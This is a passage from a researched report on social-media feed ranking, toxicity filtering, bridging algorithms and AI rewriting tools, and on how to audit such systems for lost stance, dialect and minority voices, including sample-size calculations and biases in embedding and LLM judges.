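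The researchers found no sign that this happened when they checked whether characteristics measured beforehand predicted survey completion differently in the two groups. That test can't detect people who left because they disliked their new feed. The reported effect is small enough for this to matter, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 0.05. Stray and colleagues couldn't test what would happen if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, but they expect a larger effect because people would adapt their posts to the new ranking.

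### Hiding toxic posts and what users then wrote

Changing what people read may also change how they write. *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2022 experiment that tested this with 742 people on Facebook, Twitter (now X) and YouTube. For six weeks, a browser extension hid from the treatment group every post and comment that Detoxify scored above 0.3, roughly the level at which three in ten raters would call a text toxic. Hiding posts is harsher than ranking them lower, because users can't find them by scrolling further.

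The extension hid 6.6% of the content the platforms would have shown, and the average toxicity of what people saw fell by 73%. The average toxicity of their own posts and comments fell by 30% on Facebook and 25% on Twitter, but did not change significantly on YouTube, where people mostly watch videos.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues conclude that toxicity is contagious. The experiment doesn't show whether people developed calmer habits or just had fewer insults to answer. In the second case, their tone would probably return to normal soon after the hiding stopped. People also spent 9% less time on Facebook and 22% more on a group of 38 other sites, mostly social media, where the extension hid nothing.

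An experiment with 8 million users of a TikTok-like platform in India suggests that less exposure doesn't always have this effect. Kalra (2025) replaced the ranked feed with randomly chosen posts. Users given the random feed saw 27% less toxic content and used the platform 35% less, but shared a larger proportion of the toxic posts they saw. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because sharing is different from writing and a random feed changes much more than toxicity.

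Of these feed experiments, the one on hiding toxic posts came closest to measuring the range of views. The researchers used GPT-4o to sort what people saw into 26 topics. The share about law, government and politics didn't change significantly, so the filter didn't simply remove politics. But like the topic check on the gun-law chats, these counts don't measure which stances people saw.

### Ranking by approval from both sides

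Bridging-based ranking promotes posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. Revel, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Representative Ranking for Deliberation in the Public Sphere*, give a simple version:

score = lowest approval rate in any group

Suppose two political groups of 100 people each vote on three posts.

| Post | Group A approves | Group B approves | Total votes | Bridging score |
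|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Police keep stopping my sons because they're Black" | 90 | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| "Thanks to everyone who cleared the snow" | 45 | 45 | 90 | 45% |
| "Group A hates this country" | 5 | 80 | 85 | 5% |

The complaint about the police ranks first by total votes, but the thanks for clearing the snow ranks first by bridging score, though fewer than half of either group approved of it. Bridging keeps the insult at the bottom but gives the complaint nearly the same score. The formula uses only votes, so it can't distinguish posts that one group rejects as abusive from posts that the group rejects as unwelcome.

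Community Notes on X uses a more elaborate version. Contributors write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other contributors rate them. *Birdwatch* (2022), named after the feature's original title, describes an algorithm that learns people's viewpoints from their past ratings instead of sorting them into groups. In simplified form, it fits this equation:

predicted rating = constant + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

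If raters with positive positions like a note and those with negative positions reject it, the last term accounts for the split and the note's estimated helpfulness stays low. A note that both sides like gets a high estimate. X replaced a majority rule with this algorithm in 2022.

Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026), in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, compared 8,805 notes from before and after the change from majority rule. Contributors divided less neatly into two camps after the change, even though the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Fewer notes received a verdict of helpful or unhelpful under the new rule. Other things changed on the platform during the same months, so the algorithm may not be the only cause. But fewer verdicts are a predictable drawback of requiring agreement across political lines. An accurate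 note about a disputed subject can stay hidden because one side won't approve it.

Bridging can help people who face abuse. Meta added a version of it to its comment ranking in 2021, after people in internal experiments saw fewer bullying comments, according to *AI and the Future of Digital Public Squares* (2024).

### How a complaint loses readers

A minority may be too small or too scattered to count as one of the groups whose approval matters. *Bridging Systems* (2023) points out that some people on the left and right may share a prejudice against a disadvantaged minority. If both sides dislike Roma families, for example, a post blaming them for litter could get a high bridging score, while the families' own complaint about evictions could get a low one.

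Ranking by content has a different weakness, because it can push down legitimate complaints. The Perspective-based algorithm that moved toxic posts down also penalised "moral outrage", which includes anger at people or organisations that seem to violate the author's ethical standards, and "alienation", which includes framing an issue as us against them. A resident's post saying "They've ignored the lead in our water for six years because we live on the poor side of town" would probably score on both. Adding a personal story would help, since it counts for three times as much as either penalty, but residents shouldn't have to describe a sick child to keep their place in a feed. The algorithm also subtracts toxicity scores, so it repeats the classifiers' errors with dialect.

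Posts with identical words can reach different numbers of people. In *Whose Posts Get Ranked*, Wang and Singhal (2026) studied 1,366 feeds on Bluesky, a social network where independent developers can supply their own ranking algorithms. They compared posts by different authors that had the same text and similar ages. In 33% of these matched sets, one copy made a feed's top 50 while another didn't. Authors new to a feed got less exposure, and when they had more followers than the other author, they still lost 74% of direct comparisons. This is a correlation, but it suggests that someone who joins a discussion to report a problem may reach fewer people than a regular would.

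### A rule that reserves space

*Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) notes that no one had systematically compared how well bridging and other methods represent different groups. Revel and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, propose adding a guarantee called justified representation. If *n* users vote and the platform highlights *k* comments, then in any group of at least *n/k* users who all approve of the same comment, at least one must approve of a highlighted comment.

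In their example, six users vote and the platform highlights three comments. The three with the most approval across political lines all appeal to the same two people, one from each side. The other four users approve of none of these, although they form two pairs and each pair agrees on a comment. A group needs two users (6/3) to qualify, so the rule includes a comment for each pair.

The researchers tried the rule on comments about campus protests, and more users had a comment they approved of among those selected. Measures of conversational quality barely fell. Unlike the feed experiments, this test directly measured whose views remained visible.

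The guarantee still depends on the group's size. If a platform highlights ten comments, a group needs a tenth of the voters to qualify. A complaint about wheelchair ramps that only 3% of voters support could be left out. The platform would have to highlight 34 comments to guarantee that group a place, and few readers would read them all.

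## How to test a system that cleans up discourse

Revel and colleagues checked whose views stayed visible, but most other studies did not. In the table, "reader inference" means what readers conclude about a writer from the text. An error gap is a difference between groups in how often a system flags harmless speech or misses abuse.

| Quantity | Study | Method | Left unmeasured |
|---|---|---|---|
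| Hostility | Chen and Chen | Programs predict human toxicity ratings from polished messages | Stance, dialect, human readers of the polished text |
| Hostility | Stray and colleagues | Surveys of warmth towards each party | Range of views left in the feed |
| Stance | Tsirtsis and colleagues | Classifiers score posts before and after editing | Hostility, human readers of the edits |
| Stance | Argyle and colleagues | Surveys of views on gun laws | Whether the rewrites weakened arguments |
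| Spread of views | Tessler and colleagues | Group members rate their own positions | Dialect, trust between members |
| Dialect | *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* | Models choose between dialect and standard endings | Which suggestions writers accept |
| Authorship | *The Assistant Erased You* | Programs try to recognise authors after rewriting | Whether friends still recognise them |
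| Reader inference | Röttger and colleagues | People answer questions about a text and its writer | Dialect, authorship |
| Error gaps | Sabadin and colleagues | Five systems judge harmless and hateful sentences in 11 languages | Effects on real discussions |

None of these studies measured all seven quantities for one system. Measuring them together matters because a system can easily reduce hostility by deleting arguments or standardising dialect. A full audit would combine the studies' methods, testing the system first on specially written messages and last in real communities.

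### What must change and what must survive

Before testing, auditors should list what the system is supposed to change and what it must leave alone. For a tool that rewrites hostile comments, the first list might contain slurs, insults and contempt for a group. The second might contain the writer's position, how strongly they hold it, their reasons, who they blame, their dialect and their anger at a policy. Threats need a separate rule, because a polite rewrite hides the danger from the recipient.

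To write the lists, auditors must make decisions that a toxicity score hides. "The mayor is a liar" is both an insult and an accusation that may be true. A tool that changes it to "The mayor has made some inaccurate statements" passes if the original sentence is on the first list and fails if it is on the second. Auditors should therefore publish their lists before they see any results.

### Matched messages

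Test messages should vary hostility, stance and dialect independently. If every hostile message were in dialect, nobody could tell whether the tool was reacting to the hostility or the dialect. Two levels of each give eight versions of a message. One version might be "They be raising the rent every year, so we need a cap." Another would replace "They be raising" with "They raise", and a third would add "you idiot" to the dialect version. Four of the eight would oppose the cap.

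Speakers of the dialect should write or check these messages. Sabadin and colleagues advise against relying on machine translation, because it tests how a system handles translated text rather than the way people speak. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) uses two existing collections of matched text that could be a starting point. One pairs tweets in African American English with standard versions written by people. The other uses rules to convert standard English into five varieties, including Appalachian and Indian English. This method is quicker but can produce sentences that nobody would say.

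Some test pairs should have the same text but different contexts. Sabadin and colleagues give the example "don't tell your mum about our chats", which is alarming if an adult stranger sends it to a 13-year-old and harmless if an older sibling sends it about a surprise present. A system that receives only the text will treat both the same, so it must get one of them wrong.

### Three controls

Some readers will misunderstand a message even when no tool has changed it. Auditors can measure how often this happens by including a condition with no intervention, so that they don't attribute these misunderstandings to the tool.

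Human editors should also edit the messages, under the same instructions as the tool. If skilled editors also can't remove the hostility from a message without weakening its claim, the task may be impossible for that message. *The Assistant Erased You* calls for human baselines that match the amount of editing, which would make the comparison fairer because an editor who changes three words will naturally preserve more than a tool that changes thirty.

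The remaining control is a plain paraphrase, such as the back-translation that Chen and Chen used. Back-translation works less well for dialect because it will probably produce standard English. A better control would be a paraphrase written in the same dialect by someone who speaks it.

Filters and ranking systems don't reword posts, so the baseline for them is not a paraphrase but hiding or demoting the same number of posts at random. Any system that hides a tenth of all posts will hide some dissent, and this baseline shows whether it hides more dissent than random selection would.

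### Readers, refusals and results by group

The judges should include speakers of the dialect, members of the groups that the hostile messages target, and people on both sides of the issue. Each should see only one version of a message, without knowing whether a tool has changed it. They can answer specific questions: What does the writer want, and why? Whom do they blame? Do they insult anybody? Does this sound like someone who speaks your dialect? If the writers answer the same questions about what they meant, the auditors can measure how much the judges misunderstood them.

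Auditors should publish separate results for each group of readers as well as each group of writers. If most dialect speakers find a rewrite mocking but most other readers find it respectful, an average would hide the disagreement.

A test also has to count refusals and deletions as outcomes. A tool might receive 500 messages in dialect and 500 in standard English, refuse 80 of the dialect messages and 20 of the standard ones, and preserve the stance of 95% of the rest in each group. The developer could truthfully report 95% for both groups, but only 399 of the 500 dialect messages (80%) would reach readers with their stance intact, compared with 456 of the standard ones (91%).

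Tsirtsis and colleagues left refusals and reversed posts out of their main analysis, which is reasonable for a study of what people are likely to post. An audit of the tool should include both, because they are among its worst failures.

### How many posts an audit needs

A small audit can easily miss a serious error gap. Let p₁ and p₂ be the false positive rates for two groups. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, an audit needs about this many harmless posts from each group:

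n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection, which statisticians call power. For rates of 10% and 5%, 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.0475) / 0.0025 gives about 430 posts per group. Distinguishing 10% from 7.5% would take about 2,000 per group.

The formula assumes that the posts are unrelated. If each author supplies five posts and the results for one author's posts have a correlation of 0.1, the audit needs 1.4 times as many posts, or about 600 per group. Testing each message in both a standard and a dialect version can reduce the number. If the filter never flags a standard version without also flagging the dialect version, about 155 pairs are enough, but if its errors on the two versions are unrelated, pairing doesn't reduce the number. To compare how often the filter misses abuse, the auditors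 need a separate sample of hostile posts.

Comparing many groups creates another problem, because one will come last even if the system's true error rate is the same for all of them. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten language varieties, each with a true error rate of 10%. The gap between the highest and lowest measured error rates averaged 9.2 percentage points with 100 posts per variety and 4.6 with 400. The researchers recommend shuffling the results among the groups many times to see how large a gap chance would produce, then reporting how far the observed gap exceeds it. They estimate that detecting one variety with an error rate 5 percentage points higher than the others takes about 800 posts per variety.

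### An invented audit of two systems

The figures in this example are invented. A forum has two camps of equal size on rent control. Readers place the camps' unedited posts at 0.2 and 0.8 on a scale from 0 (against) to 1 (for), and give the posts an average hostility score of 60 out of 100. Two systems then rewrite the posts.

| | Hostility | Camp against | Camp for | Mean stance | Stance variance | Variance lost |
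|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 60 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.0900 | – |
| System A | 20 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.0441 | 51% |
| System B | 35 | 0.21 | 0.79 | 0.50 | 0.0841 | 7% |

Each camp starts 0.3 from the mean, so the variance is 0.3², or 0.09. System A reduces that distance to 0.21 and the variance to 0.0441, which is 49% of the original. An auditor who measured only hostility and mean stance would choose System A, since it removes more hostility and neither system moves the mean.

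The loss looks larger or smaller depending on which measure the auditors report. System A removes 51% of the variance but only 30% of the distance between the camps. Both figures are correct, and publishing both makes it harder for anyone to cite only the one that suits them.

System A removes more stance variance than System B, and its larger reduction in hostility doesn't fully explain the difference. Suppose the forum applied System A to a random 62.5% of posts and left the others alone. Average hostility would fall to 35, the same as with System B. But the posts would lose 32% of their stance variance, more than four times the 7% lost under System B.

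The mean stays the same only because the camps are equally large. If 80% of members opposed rent control, the unedited posts would average 0.32. System A would move that average to 0.374, which makes the majority look less opposed than it is, while System B would move it only to 0.326.

The mean and variance would not reveal scrambled positions like those in the first rent control table, so the audit should also report how many posts changed sides and whether readers could still identify the writers' reasons.

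### Toxicity classifiers as judges

Human readers are slow and expensive, so developers will want programs to score the rewrites. A toxicity classifier is the obvious choice for measuring hostility, but if the rewriting tool already uses that classifier to choose among possible versions, a good score mainly shows that the tool picks versions the classifier rates well.

The classifier's biases can also make a loss of dialect look like a success. If a tool changed "I saw his ass yesterday" to "I saw him yesterday", the message's Perspective toxicity score would fall almost to zero, even though the tool had removed only the dialect. Testing on harmless dialect messages exposes this error, because a lower toxicity score can't reflect less hostility when there was none to begin with.

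Protasov and colleagues tried to improve the scores by comparing each rewrite with the original and with a human rewrite, instead of scoring it alone. The new scores matched people's judgments better in eight of nine languages. But they still rely on the same classifier, and any rewrite that the classifier rates at least as neutral as the human one gets full marks on this part of the score, even if the rewrite also removes the complaint.

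### Embeddings that confuse style with meaning

Developers often use embeddings to check that a rewrite has kept its meaning. In *Focus On Facts*, Adeola (2026) tested how well one small embedding model does this. An LLM produced two versions of each of 8,327 texts. One kept the facts but changed the style, and the other kept nearly every word but changed a fact, for example by replacing "magnesium" with "beryllium". The embedding model rated the version with the wrong fact as closer to the original in 99.58% of cases.

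The test was harsh, because the faithful versions were on average almost five times as long as the originals. Length doesn't fully explain the result, since the model also tended to prefer the false version when the faithful one had added the least length. Special training raised the share of correct choices from 0.42% to only 29.37%. Larger models may do better, but a high similarity score from a model like this is no evidence that a rewrite kept "not" in the right place.

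Arguments on opposite sides of the same claim are also hard to tell apart, and *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) treats them as the hardest case. A rewrite that reverses a writer's position may therefore score as more similar to the original than one that keeps the position in new words.

Embedding similarity can also stay high when dialect is lost. Yang found that an embedding model gave tweets in African American English and their standard versions an average similarity of 0.92, while unrelated texts averaged 0.41. For the five rule-converted varieties, similarity exceeded 0.98. These scores correctly show that the meaning stayed roughly the same, but a developer who used them to show that a tool preserves everything about a message would overlook the lost dialect.

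### LLM judges that share the rewriter's bias

An LLM judge can answer more specific questions than an embedding model can, such as whom a writer blames, but it may make the same mistakes as the LLM that rewrote the message. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that LLM judges overrate models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same company or family. If the judge and the other model make the same mistake, the judge marks the wrong answer as correct.

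In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models compare one another's answers to general questions. Judges favoured their own family by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, after the researchers accounted for the quality of each family's answers. This may be partly because models favour text that is easy for them to predict. Swapping the order of the answers changed the judges' verdict in 55% of comparisons. The size of the bias may differ for rewrites of hostile speech, which the study did not test.

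Choosing a judge from another company reduces the family bias but may not remove a bias that most LLMs share. In *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), all the models tested on political stance softened strong judgments towards neutral. If the judge in the invented audit did this and never gave a stance below 0.3 or above 0.7, it would score the original camps at 0.3 and 0.7. It would give the same scores to System A's versions, which are at 0.29 and 0.71, so the audit would show that System A had lost no variance.

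Auditors can test any automatic judge by planting errors in rewrites and counting how many it detects. They could reverse the stance in 100 rewrites, delete the main reason in another 100 and standardise the dialect in another 100. A judge that misses half of the reversals may still help pick out obvious failures, but people should make the final judgment.

### Randomising whole communities

Tests on prepared messages can't show what happens when people read one another's edited posts for months. That requires a field trial that randomly assigns the system to whole communities. Randomly assigning it to individuals is more common but can miss convergence entirely.

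In the network model of two camps, ordinary conversation narrows the gap between them from 0.4 to 0.286. Suppose a random half of each camp gets a tool that moves each post a tenth of the way toward the tool's preferred opinion. Users and non-users read the same mixture of edited and unedited posts, so the gap between camps narrows to 0.253 among both users and non-users. Comparing the two groups would therefore show no effect on opinions. Detecting the extra convergence requires a comparison with a similar forum that never had the tool.

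Felton (2026) makes the same argument about teenagers' mental health in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. A trial in which one teenager leaves social media while her friends stay on it can't measure what happens when a whole generation joins. Felton suggests that trials of whole groups could also help researchers study widespread access to generative AI. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues that such spillover generally makes trials of individuals underestimate the effects of social media.

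For example, *Network experimentation at scale* (2020) describes an experiment on Facebook Stories that compared a trial randomising individuals with one randomising groups of users who often interacted. The feature's effect on people who created stories was larger in the trial of groups, and wasn't statistically significant in the trial of individuals. But if a ranking system promotes some people's posts at the expense of others', comparing the two sets of people will exaggerate the system's benefit.

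In a small study of AI suggestions, *AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation*, Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025) randomised whole chat sessions, with 20 in each of three conditions. Participants discussed a political topic in groups of three or four and could change groups after each three-minute round. One condition had no AI. In the second, GPT-4o suggested messages that firmly defended the writer's own stance. In the third, the suggested messages also acknowledged the views of others in the group.

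With the acknowledging suggestions, groups became more politically mixed than in sessions without AI. The correlation between group members' stances fell by 0.135 on average. Suggestions that took only the writer's side had no significant effect on this measure. Only 6.4% of participants in the whole project changed their stance, so the groups became more mixed because people chose different group members rather than because they came to agree.

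In Huq and colleagues' study, how much a participant used the AI didn't predict how much their distance from the rest of their group changed, so comparing heavy and light users would have missed the effect. But the researchers took people's stances from surveys and measured the messages mainly for tone, so their results don't show whether the suggestions weakened anyone's argument. The participants were also paid strangers, and the sessions lasted about half an hour.

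Trials that randomize whole communities need many more people than trials that randomize individuals, because members of one community resemble one another. With 20 forums of 500 people and a correlation of just 0.02 between members of the same forum, 10,000 participants provide about as much information as 910 unrelated people, so adding forums helps far more than adding members to the existing ones.

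Finding enough communities is hard. Foote and colleagues asked the moderators of 58 Reddit communities to join their trial, and seven communities agreed. At that rate, recruiting 40 would mean asking about 330. *Post Guidance for Online Communities* (2024), a test of a moderation tool on Reddit, included 97,616 people from only 33 communities, and each person joined the experiment individually when they began to write a post. Reddit employees helped to recruit the communities, which outside researchers can't usually arrange. A trial might attract more communities if all of them eventually received the system, in random order.

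The trial should survey members' opinions as well as score their posts, because a tool can make posts more alike while opinions still differ. It should also follow people who stop posting, since a forum can become calmer and more uniform just by losing its dissenters. Felton adds that the effects over a few weeks may differ from those over years, and that giving up a technology may not simply reverse the effects of adopting it. Withdrawing a writing tool therefore gives only indirect evidence about the effects of introducing it.

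### Who should set the trade-off

Whether System A or System B is better depends on the purpose of the discussion, so calculation alone can't settle it. System A removes 15 more points of hostility than System B but loses 44 more points of variance. A support group for survivors of abuse might reasonably choose A, because an insult there can do great harm and political variety matters less. A council consulting residents on rent control should choose B, because the consultation is meant to find out how strongly they disagree.

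When writers use a tool on their own messages, they are the natural people to decide, as Protasov and colleagues suggest. But the company still chooses which suggestion to show first, and it may earn more from the version writers like than from the one that represents them best.

When a system acts on everybody's posts, writers can't decide alone, because other people have to live with the hostility. The platform shouldn't decide alone either, because it has a commercial interest in the result. The community is a better choice, and *Post Guidance for Online Communities* cites research indicating that self-moderating communities can make more legitimate decisions. Foote and colleagues partly did this by asking moderators, who consulted their teams. But moderators are only part of the community, and they may value a quiet forum more than other members do.

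A vote of all members would have a different weakness. If 5% of a forum's members write in a dialect that the filter often flags, the other 95% get a calmer forum and suffer almost none of the harm. Some limits, such as a maximum gap in false positive rates between groups and a right to appeal removals, should therefore not be subject to a majority vote. A regulator or an independent auditor could enforce them, after consulting the people most likely to be silenced and those most likely to face abuse. Within those limits, each community could choose between systems like A and B, as long as it could see the figures for both and change its mind later.
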